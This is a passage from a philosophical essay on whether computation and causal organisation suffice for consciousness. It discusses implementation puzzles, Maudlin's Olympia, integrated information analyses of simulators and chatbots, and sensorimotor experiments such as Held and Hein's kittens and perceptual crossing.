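A clock with a dial can implement the pair if each overall state has just one label. But the combinatorial version needs separate regions for A and B, and changing only B's region must change A's next state but not B's. The clock and the dial are separate regions, but neither affects the other, so they don't meet this condition. A brain-sized automaton would impose billions of such conditions, and hardly any physical systems would meet them all.

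Chalmers's definition still has a loophole. If every part of a three-part system records the complete previous state of all three, along with the input, then each part holds enough information for someone to map it to whatever value the automaton requires. But the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, so no realistic system could work like this. Chalmers nevertheless thinks his definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, though he left the details open. The loophole matters most to people who think the right organisation guarantees a mind as a matter of logic. Chalmers claims only that it does so by natural law, so a physically impossible system is not a counterexample.

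He also suspects that requiring a separate region for each part is too strict, since many ordinary computers move the same piece of data around in memory.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) objects to relying on what a system would have done with different inputs. He argues for a weaker version of Putnam's theorem, in which every open system, over a limited period, implements an automaton's run on a particular input. If that run were enough for an experience, a rock would have the experience too.

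A functionalist can answer that a run isn't enough, but it is fair to ask why. Chalmers himself cites an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the brain that is currently idle. This changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it could make a present headache vanish. Integrated information theorists accept that disabling a silent unit can change an experience, and Chalmers has to accept it too if he ties experience to the whole organisation. This is a serious problem for his view, but it doesn't make the organisation depend on an interpreter, because whether a blocked connection would have carried a signal is a physical fact.

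### Piccinini's digits and Lerchner's melody

Chalmers allows that nearly everything implements some computation, if only a trivial one. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) gives a narrower account, on which most things don't compute. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to a rule. The rule must be medium-independent, meaning that it depends only on differences between the states, so voltages, gears or anything else with enough distinguishable states could implement it. A stomach isn't a computer on this account, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food.

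A digital computer's digits are the states that its mechanism distinguishes. Engineers can choose to call them 0 and 1, but the mechanism determines which voltages count as the same digit. The digits also don't have to mean anything, which is why Piccinini hopes to explain computation without an interpreter.

Lerchner objects to this account with his example of voltages that could represent a melody or stock prices, which he calls the melody paradox. The laws of physics fix the order of a device's voltages, but someone could decode them differently and get the melody backwards, or read them at a different level of detail and get noise. He concludes that the mechanism provides only the physical states, and that a mapmaker must supply the symbols they stand for.

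Even the renaming in this example has limits. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, one of Lerchner's readings, opens with three repeated notes and then a lower one. If each pitch has its own voltage, the device produces one voltage three times and then another. Played backwards, the opening has a single note followed by three repeated ones. To hear this in the device, a reader must take the same voltage for one note on the first step and a different note on the second. The reader is then using the time as part of the code, much as Putnam did with the rock, rather than just renaming the voltages.

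The stock-price reading is just a renaming, which a functionalist can accept. The noise reading is different because it changes which voltages count as the same. Lerchner lists it with the other readings as if it supported the same point, but it raises the problem of the three-range gate.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai base their defence of functionalism on this kind of distinction. They propose two criteria that any computational property must meet to be a candidate for what consciousness consists in.

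The criterion of *system-intrinsic instantiation* requires that a property still hold after any renaming of the system's states that leaves their transitions unchanged, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the x- and y-axes. For the two-range gate, being an AND gate rather than an OR gate fails this test, but having one state that appears at the output only when both inputs are in that state passes.

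The other criterion is *causal-dynamical organisation under intervention*. The system's variables must constrain one another, and this must show in how the system responds when someone changes one of them. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, fails this criterion. It responds reliably to a change in temperature, but on a simple description it has only one variable, so there are no others for that variable to constrain.

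Ma and Kanai don't claim that meeting both criteria makes a system conscious. A small network that settles into stored patterns meets both, but they don't think it is a plausible candidate for consciousness.

They then sort the choices that go into a computational description into three tiers:

| Tier | What someone chooses | What constrains the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Names for states, such as "1" or a musical note | Nothing in the system |
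| Partition | The system's boundary, its variables and states, and which interventions to consider | Theory and experiment |
| Grain | The level of detail at which to analyse its causal organisation | The system's own dynamics, given a criterion and a partition |

Ma and Kanai concede to Lerchner and Searle that labels depend on an interpreter. A partition of physical states is different because a misplaced one, such as a wrong boundary between high and low voltage, can lead to false predictions. Ma and Kanai also admit that grain is independent of observers only once someone has chosen a sensible partition, and that they have no rule by which a system could determine its own partition. Their defence therefore depends on how well theory and experiment can determine it.

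### Testing the partition on the three-range gate

An engineer could sort the gate's three ranges into two groups in three ways: by grouping the middle range with the low one, the middle with the high, or the low with the high.

Experiment rules out the last of these, which groups low and high together. If low and high are both called X and the middle is called Y, two low inputs give a low output, so X and X give X. But a low and a high input give a middle output, so X and X also give Y. The engineer can't predict the gate's output from this description, whatever the groups are called. Ma and Kanai are right that this is a different kind of failure from an unusual choice of names.

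But the AND and OR groupings both pass. Each correctly predicts the result of every intervention it can describe, and they never contradict each other about a voltage, so no experiment on the gate can show that one of them is wrong.

Ma and Kanai's further test is whether a partition hides stable relations that a rival partition captures. The AND grouping hides the difference between low and middle, and the OR grouping hides the difference between middle and high. Both therefore do worse by this standard than the description with three ranges.

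Their tier of grain can give the same verdict. One of the measures they suggest is Erik Hoel's effective information. To apply it to a gate, an experimenter sets every combination of inputs equally often and works out how many bits of information the output carries about the inputs. With three ranges there are nine combinations. One gives low, one gives high and seven give middle, so the measure is

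(1/9) log₂ 9 + (1/9) log₂ 9 + (7/9) log₂ (9/7) ≈ 0.99 bits

With two values there are four combinations, and one value comes up once and the other three times:

(1/4) log₂ 4 + (3/4) log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits

Now suppose the gate is faulty. Its output is still high when both inputs are high, but otherwise it is randomly low or middle.

| Description | Effective information, reliable gate | Effective information, faulty gate |
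|---|---|---|
| Three ranges | 0.99 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Middle grouped with low (AND) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Middle grouped with high (OR) | 0.81 bits | 0.01 bits |

The measure favours three ranges for the reliable gate and AND for the faulty one, regardless of anyone's preferences about the gate. This is good evidence that a system's dynamics can select a grain. But the result depends on comparing all three descriptions. If an experimenter has already decided to use two values, the measure can't distinguish between AND and OR for the reliable gate. So the partition is as secure as Ma and Kanai suggest only if it leaves open the distinctions among states that the grain is supposed to settle.

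A functionalist could instead look at what the gate is connected to. Egan, in her *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, discusses a system that moves an arm when either or both of its sensors respond, and it would be natural to call this an OR. Piccinini also uses a mechanism's immediate surroundings to determine what it computes. Shagrir answers that the arm might move a little at middle voltages and a lot at high ones. Someone would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving, which is the original problem again. He adds that if the surroundings determine which computation matters, implementing the right automaton isn't by itself enough for a mind.

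In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also give them rational grounds for choosing one computational description. This seems right for a psychologist explaining an animal's behaviour, who may have good reason to describe a circuit in its brain as computing OR. But the AND pattern is still in the circuit, and if organisation is enough for experience, that pattern still counts even if psychologists have no use for it.

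### One circuit with two organisations

Shagrir uses this result against Chalmers. He adds another three-range gate, whose output always falls in the lower of its two inputs' ranges. It is an AND on both groupings. Four gates in a row, alternating between this one and the original, therefore implement two different computations:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle grouped with low | AND | AND | AND | AND |
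| Middle grouped with high | AND | OR | AND | OR |

The gates are separate parts and respond reliably to every input, so the row satisfies Chalmers's conditions twice. Shagrir argues that engineers could use such gates to build a machine that implements both an automaton sufficient for a mind and another equally complex automaton. They could even build one that implements the same automaton twice, in different states, so that one mind sees a red ball while the other sees a blue one. He admits he has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows what kind of automaton a mind would require.

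Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have two minds, for example if a powerful computer ran two AI programs. Those programs would normally use different memory or take turns, but Shagrir's two automata use the same gates at the same time. Shagrir finds the extra minds hard to believe in, since they would be deluded and would have no effects of their own.

One way to avoid them is to say that only the most detailed automaton counts, which for the original gate is the one with three ranges. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, and says that a person would then have no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. That seems too strong, because she would still have a complex organisation, and a functionalist could say that her mind had always depended on the three-state organisation. But then a silicon copy made of two-state parts might not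 share her experiences, even if it matched a correct but coarser description of her brain. Proponents of integrated information theory also choose a single grain, but they do so because they think that experience itself is definite.

None of this means that an interpreter affects what the gate does. Suppose its output goes to two circuits, one that responds to anything above 2.5 volts and one that responds only above 5 volts. Both ways of grouping the voltages then affect what happens next, whether or not anyone describes them. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf suggest in *The indeterminacy of computation* that a single neural structure might perform several cognitive functions in roughly this way.

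In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe such cases as ones in which there is no fact about which function a system is computing. This is a problem for anyone who needs a single answer, but functionalists about consciousness can reply that the gate has both patterns, and that each is a fact about it. They can say this even if Searle is right that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1, because their view doesn't require it to be one.

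Computationalists need a way to decide which of a system's patterns matter to experience, and the theory of computation can't provide one. A woman with a burned hand still feels pain if a neuroscientist groups her neurons' voltages differently. Chalmers can say that every sufficiently complex pattern counts, and accept the extra minds this implies. Ma and Kanai can say that one grain counts, but they admit that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

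## Whether a simulation has the causal organisation it describes

Even if a circuit's causal patterns don't depend on an interpreter, a computer running a model of a brain may hold only a description of the brain's patterns, not the patterns themselves. Critics of computationalism often point out that a computer can model every reaction in photosynthesis without making any sugar. Defenders reply that a simulated pocket calculator really does add. If a phone runs a model of a calculator and someone enters 7 + 5 on the modelled keys, she gets 12.

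The examples differ because glucose is a substance, with certain atoms in a certain arrangement, while adding is getting from numbers to their sum. Someone who thinks pain is a chemical process will compare experience to glucose, and someone who thinks it is a form of organisation will compare it to adding, so neither example can settle the dispute. Ma and Kanai make this point about photosynthesis. A graphics chip makes no glucose because it lacks a chloroplast's chemistry, but whether it also lacks what experience needs depends on whether experience belongs to the chemistry or to some coarser pattern. Searle would reject the calculator example because he thinks the display shows a sum only to someone who reads it.

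The Watt governor is a third kind of case. A computer that calculates what a governor would do and sends the result to the engine's steam valve really keeps the engine at a steady speed. If the computer is disconnected from the valve, it regulates nothing, although the calculation is the same. If experience is a way of dealing with one's surroundings, as enactivists think, it may be more like this regulation than like glucose or sums.

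Kanai and Ma replace these analogies with definitions. A system *simulates* another if an observer can read its states as standing for the other's states. It *implements* a computation if it meets roughly Chalmers's conditions. It *intrinsically realises* the computation if the differences between the states involved also affect the system's own behaviour, rather than being groupings an observer chose. It *duplicates* the other system if it also has the same physical constitution. A film of a brain only simulates it. A running model might simulate a brain and also realise its organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't show that it has no experience. A functionalist would say that a system that realises the right organisation has the experience, while a biological naturalist would also require some duplication.

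### Causes in the vehicle and in the content

Lerchner thinks that running a program can never be more than simulation. His reason depends on a distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a meaning, such as ink or sound, and its content, which is what it means. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness. Lerchner holds that only the vehicles have effects in a simulation, which is why he says that a logic gate never switches because anything hurts. In a real case of experience, he holds, the content itself has effects.

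He is right about one kind of content, the meaning a programmer gives to a variable. Suppose her model of an injured animal has a variable called "pain", which rises when a modelled nerve fires and makes a modelled leg withdraw. If she renames the variable "rainfall", every gate in the machine switches exactly as before, so the meaning she gave it has no effect.

But the test would give the same result for a brain. If a neuroscientist called a group of neurons "pain" and later renamed it, the neurons would go on firing as before. The test shows only that labels supplied from outside have no effect, not whether a brain or a computer has any content of its own.

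Lerchner identifies experience with a physical process in the living body, which would give content causal effects in brains. But functionalists can identify pain with a pattern of voltages in the same way, so he needs a separate reason to deny that such a pattern could be an experience. His reason is that symbols depend on a mapmaker, so the distinction between vehicle and content adds no independent support to his argument.

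Lerchner allows that an artificial system's physical constitution might make it conscious, but "never its syntactic architecture". If "syntactic architecture" means the programmer's labels, functionalists agree with him. If it means how the machine's parts affect one another, it is a feature of the physical machine, just as the arrangement of an engine's valves is a feature of the engine.

### Tables and recordings

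Finding out which pattern a machine has takes more than watching what it does. Kanai and Ma use a circuit with two on/off cells, *x* and *y*, and a button *u*. At each step:

next *x* = *y*

next *y* = *x* XOR *u*

The output is *x*. If both cells start at 0 and someone presses the button once, the circuit does this:

| Step | Button | x (output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
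| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The press puts a 1 into the circuit, which then passes back and forth between the cells.

A recorded replay could produce the same outputs, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, but its outputs would not change if someone pressed the button again. A lookup table that lists the right output for every possible history of presses would respond correctly, but it would have to be enormous because the number of histories doubles at each step. After 300 steps there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

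An experimenter can tell the table from the circuit only by interfering with the inside. If she sets *y* to 0 in the circuit at step 3, the circulating 1 disappears and the output stays at 0 from then on. The lookup table has no *y* to set, and altering one of its entries would make the output wrong for only one history of presses.

| Device | The recorded run | An extra press | y set to 0 at step 3 |
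|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Correct | Correct | The 1 disappears |
| Lookup table | Correct | Correct | No *y* to set |
| Replay | Correct | Wrong | No *y* to set |

Kanai and Ma allow that an engineer could build a table with a part that behaves like *y*. They would accept that this device realises the circuit's organisation, but it would no longer be just a table.

Kanai and Ma also consider an unfolded version of the circuit, which has a separate *y* for each step. Setting one of these to 0 has the same later effects as setting *y* to 0 at that step in the original. But holding *y* at 0 permanently requires holding one part in the original circuit and many in the unfolded one. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different organisations, though they don't claim that the difference matters to experience. The difference is smaller than the one between the circuit and the table.

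In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations using a lookup table. Programmers had listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine just found a suitable reply in the list. He thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. Since its replies would be as good as anyone's, this is very plausible only because we know how the machine works.

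A recording can be much more detailed than a list of outputs. In Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981), scientists separate a man's neurons and attach a device to each one that makes it fire in a preset pattern. Each neuron can then fire exactly as it would have during some experience, although none affects any other. A functionalist who requires causal organisation has to say that the experience has gone, even though each neuron's activity is the same. Someone who finds this hard to believe may think that experience depends on what actually happens in a brain, not on what would have happened in other circumstances.

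### Maudlin's Olympia

Tim Maudlin turned this thought into an argument against computationalism in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He imagined a computer made of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0, and supposed that running its program is enough for some experience. He then designed a much simpler machine, Olympia, that goes through the same run by moving an arm along a row of troughs and carrying out a fixed list of actions. On its own, Olympia only replays the run, but Maudlin attached copies of the original computer to it, each paused at a different stage. If anything differs from the list, one of the copies takes over.

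A smaller version of Olympia can be built from the two-cell circuit. A rotating drum, like the one in a music box, sets *x* and *y* to their recorded values at each step. Beside it is a copy of the circuit for each step, already set to the recorded values for that step. At each step, a catch compares the button and both cells with the recording. If any of them differs, the catch stops the drum and starts that step's copy with the new values. While the catches work, the machine responds correctly to extra presses and to someone setting *y* to 0. If they jam, it only replays the recording. But if nobody interferes during the run, the copies never start, whether or not the catches are jammed.

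Maudlin's argument against computationalism goes roughly as follows:

1. According to computationalism, a system has a certain experience if it runs a certain program, and running the program is what gives it that experience.
2. To run the program, a system must be able to respond correctly to inputs that never occur.
3. Olympia can do this if her catches work, and can't if they are jammed.
4. So jamming the catches should take away her experience.
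5. But during the run, exactly the same activity takes place whether or not the catches are jammed.
6. A system's experience over a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period.
7. So jamming the catches can't take away her experience, which contradicts step 4.

The computationalist seems to face a dilemma. If they reject the second step, a replay would be enough for an experience, and it would be hard to deny that Putnam's rock has experiences too. If they reject the sixth, machinery that does nothing can make the difference between having an experience and having none.

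One could reject the sixth step and accept that idle machinery matters, as supporters of integrated information theory already do. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list the difference between silent and disabled neurons among the theory's predictions, but it would be hard to confirm. Disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway changes no other neuron's activity during the experience, so the person would say the same things at the time and form the same memories.

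Other replies deny the third step. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), Colin Klein argued that whether a system is computing depends on the dispositions of its active material. On this view, a system can run a program on some inputs without extra machinery for other inputs, so attaching idle copies to a replay doesn't turn it into a computer.

Kanai and Ma similarly require that the parts that would determine what happened in other circumstances also be active in the actual run. In the original circuit, the part that holds *y* is used at every step, and the same part would make the difference if someone changed its value. In Olympia, the drum produces the actual run, and the copies would handle any other. By this standard Olympia never realises the circuit's organisation, so jamming the catches does not remove it. Chalmers could say something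 similar, because he suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

The difficulty is that ordinary circuits also contain parts that do nothing during a particular run. An engineer can build the XOR in the circuit's second rule from simpler gates:

*x* XOR *u* = (*x* AND NOT *u*) OR (*u* AND NOT *x*)

If both cells start at 0 and nobody presses the button, neither AND gate ever outputs a 1. She could replace both with a constant 0 and the run would be the same. Kanai and Ma could answer that the OR gate still receives the two 0s at every step. But Olympia's drum also depends at every step on the catches not having tripped. Many neurons likewise stay silent during any given headache. Kanai and Ma therefore need a clearer way to tell a silent part that is in use from one that is only a backup.

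### A four-unit network and its simulator

Olympia is imaginary, and nobody has worked out her design in detail. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, studied a simulator small enough to analyse completely. They compared a network of on/off units with a simple computer that simulates it and, like most modern computers, stores its program in memory.

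The network has four units, P, Q, R and S, so it has 2⁴ = 16 overall states. A full table of its behaviour lists each unit's next value after each state, so it has 16 × 4 = 64 entries.

The computer has 117 units. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated network's current state, and other registers store the table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among many inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one in the table. Buffers hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change. The data registers stay the same for eight updates and then hold the network's next state. The two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

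As Marshall and colleagues report, the two systems look very different under integrated information theory:

| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the network | 1 | 8 |
| Integrated as a whole? | Yes | No (φ = 0) |
| Integrated groups | One, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Amount of experience, Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each group |

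The 24 groups don't amount to a mind. When such fragments occur outside a brain's main complex, *Integrated information theory* describes them as "ontological dust" that would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

The researchers also simulated a second network, whose units follow Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The second network had a very different cause-effect structure from the first. The computer needed only a different stored table to simulate it, and the computer's own cause-effect structure stayed simple and much the same.

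They argue that a larger computer of the same design would still be fragmented, however large a system it simulated. On this view, even a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a person could lack her experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already claimed this about a flawless brain simulation. The analysis shows in detail how the claim applies to one machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious, since the objection is to the computer's design and not to silicon.

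The result shows what integrated information theory implies about this computer, not that the theory is right. A functionalist can instead look at the four data registers, which are separate parts. Changing P′ alters the registers' next contents just as changing P would alter the network's next state, so the computer seems to meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the network's automaton. The two systems have the same organisation at the level of the registers but not at the level of individual hardware units. Because they behave alike, their behaviour can't show which level matters to experience.

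Marshall and colleagues also considered coarser descriptions of the computer, which treat groups of hardware units as single larger units, and found that none gave the computer the network's cause-effect structure. Their theory requires each larger unit to be integrated itself, but the groups that would correspond to the network's units don't match the computer's integrated parts. The data also have to pass through shared bottlenecks such as the multiplexer.

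### The structure of the running process

Kanai and Ma (2026) object that analyses of this kind begin by classifying the system as a digital computer and treating its hardware elements as the units. They think this classification comes from outside the system, whereas integrated information theory is supposed to start from the system's own perspective. The right units might be combinations of hardware elements, such as weighted mixtures of many voltages, which could better capture the organisation of the running process.

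This may be so, but Kanai and Ma don't identify any such mixture in the 117-unit computer. They also need a way to exclude arbitrary mixtures, because allowing them would bring back the problem of Putnam's rock. One of their conditions is that, in the chosen description, the present state and any input or interference together determine the next state. The four registers seem to satisfy this if someone looks at them once every eight updates and leaves the stored table alone. That is a good reason to think the machine really has the simulated network's organisation, but not yet a reason to think that experience depends on organisation at that level.

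Kanai and Ma's other objection concerns the exclusion postulate, which says that among overlapping groups and levels, only one whole can be conscious. Without it, they say, a simulation could have an experience at its own coarse level, whatever was true of the hardware. But dropping exclusion would probably not be enough for the theory to count the simulator as conscious in the way the network is. Marshall and colleagues say that *no* coarse description of the simulator has the network's structure, and this depends partly on their separate rule that larger units must be integrated. A supporter of the theory would have to give up that rule too.

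Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends only on intrinsic causal organisation, two systems with the same organisation have the same experience. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. No chip will match a brain exactly, so they add an approximate version. It assumes that the difference between two systems' experiences is at most *L* times the difference between their organisations. If the organisations differ by less than ε, then the experiences differ by less than *L* × ε.

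This helps to state Godfrey-Smith's worry about slightly slow chips, which is that *L* might be large or that small errors might add up to a large *d*. But nobody knows how to measure either quantity, and *L* may not even exist if a tiny physical difference can sometimes make a large difference to experience.

Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which structure it lacks. This is a fair demand of people who only repeat that simulated water isn't wet. But supporters of integrated information theory have already answered it, and Seth has at least suggested an answer by pointing to metabolism and self-maintenance. Functionalists should likewise say which organisation is sufficient, which they haven't done. Kanai and Ma don't claim that any present computer has such an organisation.

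### Three machines

Ma and Kanai test three machines against their two criteria, which concern relabelling and intervention.

The first machine is a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and settles into one of them. In a three-unit example, units A and B push each other to match, while A and C push each other to differ, as do B and C. The units update one at a time. Each takes the value both neighbours push it towards, or keeps its own if they push it towards different values. The stored patterns, written in the order A, B, C, are 110 and 001. If 110 is changed to 100, both neighbours push B back to 1 and the network returns to 110. If 110 is changed to 000, C switches on and the network settles into 001.

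The network passes both criteria because these responses don't depend on what anyone calls the units. Ma and Kanai doubt that it is conscious because it has no model of itself, doesn't make information widely available and lacks the right continuity over time.

The second machine is a lookup table that stores the network's inputs and outputs. It lacks the network's causal organisation because interfering with its internal states doesn't produce the network's corrections and switches.

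The third is a chatbot based on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Ma and Kanai say the network's internal activity is brief, and what lasts is mostly in the stored text, external memory or fixed connection strengths. They conclude that the chatbot has no organised activity that sustains itself from one session to the next.

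That verdict is narrow, because a chatbot's activity within one conversation could matter even if none of it carried over to the next. People with severe amnesia may remember nothing from one conversation to the next, but they are conscious during each of them. Within a conversation, each new piece of text depends on all the earlier ones, and engineers usually store some of the network's intermediate results to avoid computing them again. Ma and Kanai could answer that these results only save time, because the program could recompute them from the text. Their criteria leave unclear whether a loop that runs through a written transcript is enough.

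Other positions would judge the three machines differently:

| Position | Hopfield network | Lookup table | Transformer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output functionalism | Too simple for a mind | Same as the network | Depends on how it responds |
| Organisational invariance | Has whatever experience its organisation brings, if any | May differ from the network | Depends on its organisation |
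| Integrated information theory | Perhaps a tiny experience, if the units are physically connected | Depends on its circuits | No significant experience on an ordinary computer |
| Biological and enactive views | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Lerchner would deny that running a program could make any of the three conscious. Block would ask whether their mechanisms resemble those in a brain, but he doesn't claim to know how close the resemblance must be.

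Global workspace theory isn't in the table because whether the chatbot counts as conscious under it would depend on how information moves through the chatbot. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that engineers could apparently build the relevant features into conventional systems. A supporter of the workspace theory might therefore consider a suitably designed chatbot conscious even if it ran on the kind of computer that integrated information theory rules out.

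Marshall and colleagues next plan to study neuromorphic computers, whose many parts work in parallel, somewhat as neurons do. If such a machine ran an existing chatbot and formed a single, highly integrated whole, then according to their theory it would have an experience that the same chatbot lacks on an ordinary server. This would be true even if the two gave identical replies to every question, including whether they were conscious.

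## What experiments on presence and active perception show

Experiments on animals and people can show whether taking part in something changes what they learn, do or report. In some, one subject acts while another receives similar stimulation without acting. In others, people sometimes encounter a partner who responds to them and sometimes an object that doesn't. If taking part makes a difference, we can ask whether a functional description could include it.

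### Two kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They kept most of the kittens in the dark for the first weeks of life, then put each pair in a striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness connected by chains and bars to a gondola, so that its movements also moved the other kitten, which rode inside. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the one in the harness could change what it saw by walking.

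Held and Hein then tested whether vision guided the kittens' behaviour. A normal kitten stretches out its paws as someone lowers it towards a table, blinks when something rushes at its face, and avoids the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop and a deep one. The walking kittens did all three, but the riders did not, and stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The riders' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind. Two of them later spent two days in the light outside the apparatus, and soon passed the paw and cliff tests.

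A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and Elinor Gower makes it less likely that the riders were simply bored or distressed. Each kitten walked with one eye covered and rode with the other covered, and afterwards it could guide its movements only with the eye it had used while walking. But in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk about still learned to avoid the deep side if they had watched toy cars racing around a track. Attention may therefore explain some of the effect that Held and Hein attributed to movement. In *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies*, Hein also asked which movements matter. He had found that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight, and he suspected that eye movements had to come before either.

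Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, cites the kittens as evidence that perception and action can't be separated, and suggests that such results cast doubt on whether animals have passive representations of the world at all. This goes beyond the evidence, because the tests measured the kittens' behavior, not their experience. A rider may have seen the drop without having learned to connect what it saw with its own steps.

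Functionalists can easily describe the difference between the two kittens. The walking kitten's outputs affected its next inputs, and the rider's did not. If a brain strengthens connections when movements and visual changes regularly occur together, the two kittens' brains will develop different causal organisations even if their eyes receive the same images.

### Feeling objects at a distance

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that let blind people explore a scene through their skin. A video camera controlled a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points pressed against the user's back. Users could distinguish little while the camera stood still, and felt only a pattern on their skin. When they moved the camera themselves, they learned to recognise shapes, and after training they described objects as being in front of them. In one often-repeated story, someone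 zoomed the lens without warning and the user ducked backwards, although the vibrations were on his back.

The early reports came from small groups of trained users and relied heavily on what those users said. Later researchers used far less equipment. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes a version with one light-sensitive cell and one vibrator, which is either on or off. Blindfolded people could still locate a lamp with it.

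A single on/off signal doesn't contain a location, so the user has to get it by moving. Suppose the cell is on someone's finger and the lamp is straight ahead. She moves her hand sideways by a distance *d*, loses the signal, and turns the finger through an angle θ to find it again. The lamp's distance from her first position is then

distance = *d* ÷ tan θ

If she moved 30 centimetres and had to turn her finger 45 degrees, the lamp is 30 centimetres away. If she had to turn it only 17 degrees, the lamp is about a metre away. She doesn't need to do this calculation consciously, but she can get the distance this way only if she knows how her hand has moved.

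These studies are better evidence about experience than the kitten experiments, because people can report where an object seems to be. Controlling the camera changes what they report. But a robot with one light sensor could use the same formula, so the formula doesn't explain why the lamp is present to the user as something out there.

### Perception as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, built a theory on findings like these. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, not having a picture of it in the brain. To see, people must master sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which movements change what the senses receive. Blinking, for example, interrupts what people see but not what they hear. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. On this theory, seeing differs from hearing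 because the rules differ, not because the signals arrive in different parts of the brain.

Their account of how people see a straight line shows how this could work. Suppose an eye has nine receptors:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

A long horizontal line falls on receptors 4, 5 and 6 in the eye. If the eye moves sideways, the line still falls on the same receptors, but if the eye moves up or down, the line falls on others. Even if the wires from the eye to the brain were scrambled, sideways movements would leave the signal unchanged. The brain can therefore use this lack of change to identify straight lines, whatever code the signals arrive in.

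This rule would pass Ma and Kanai's relabelling test, since it holds whatever anyone calls the receptors. It is also a functional rule. Pak gives a simplified mathematical version of the theory, in which a list of numbers *s* represents what the senses are receiving and a matrix *M* represents an action:

next *s* = *M* × *s*

The agent's current state determines which action it takes next, and a computer can follow a rule like this. O'Regan and Noë say that awareness also requires using one's mastery of how movement changes sensory input for thought and planning. They apply this requirement to a creature "or a machine for that matter".

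Noë also uses the theory to explain why the back of a tomato seems present although only the front is visible. On his account, it seems present because people know how they could bring it into view. *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach. A Critical Account* (Dell'Anna and Paternoster, 2013) discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Andy Clark raised for this explanation. If only part of an experience consists in access to what one could see, the theory still has to explain the rest, but the claim that all of it does is hard to understand.

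Dell'Anna and Paternoster also doubt that Bach-y-Rita's users had visual experiences. The device didn't give them colour, and Bach-y-Rita accepted that they didn't literally see. O'Regan and Noë reply that seeing comes in degrees, as it does for people who are colour-blind or have poor sight. But even if the users' experience was much like vision, learning to use the device also changed their brains, so these results don't show that experience depends on anything beyond the brain.

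O'Regan and Noë object to theories that attribute consciousness to rhythmic brain activity, because such theories don't explain why the rhythms should produce experience. One can also ask why mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the basis of their own theory, should produce experience. Their theory gives a good explanation of why sights differ from sounds, but a weaker one of why we experience either at all.

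### Two people on a line

De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory of participatory sense-making predicts that an interaction can itself be part of how one person understands another. The main experimental test is perceptual crossing. In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) asked whether people can recognise each other from very little information.

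Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with the members of each pair in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Small pins pressed against a finger whenever the person met one of three things, all the same size: the partner, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements from 50 pixels away. When the partners met, both felt the pins, but when one person met the lure, the partner felt nothing. The participants had to click when they thought they had met their partner.

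As Lenay and Stewart report, two thirds of the clicks came after contact with the partner:

| | Partner | Lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
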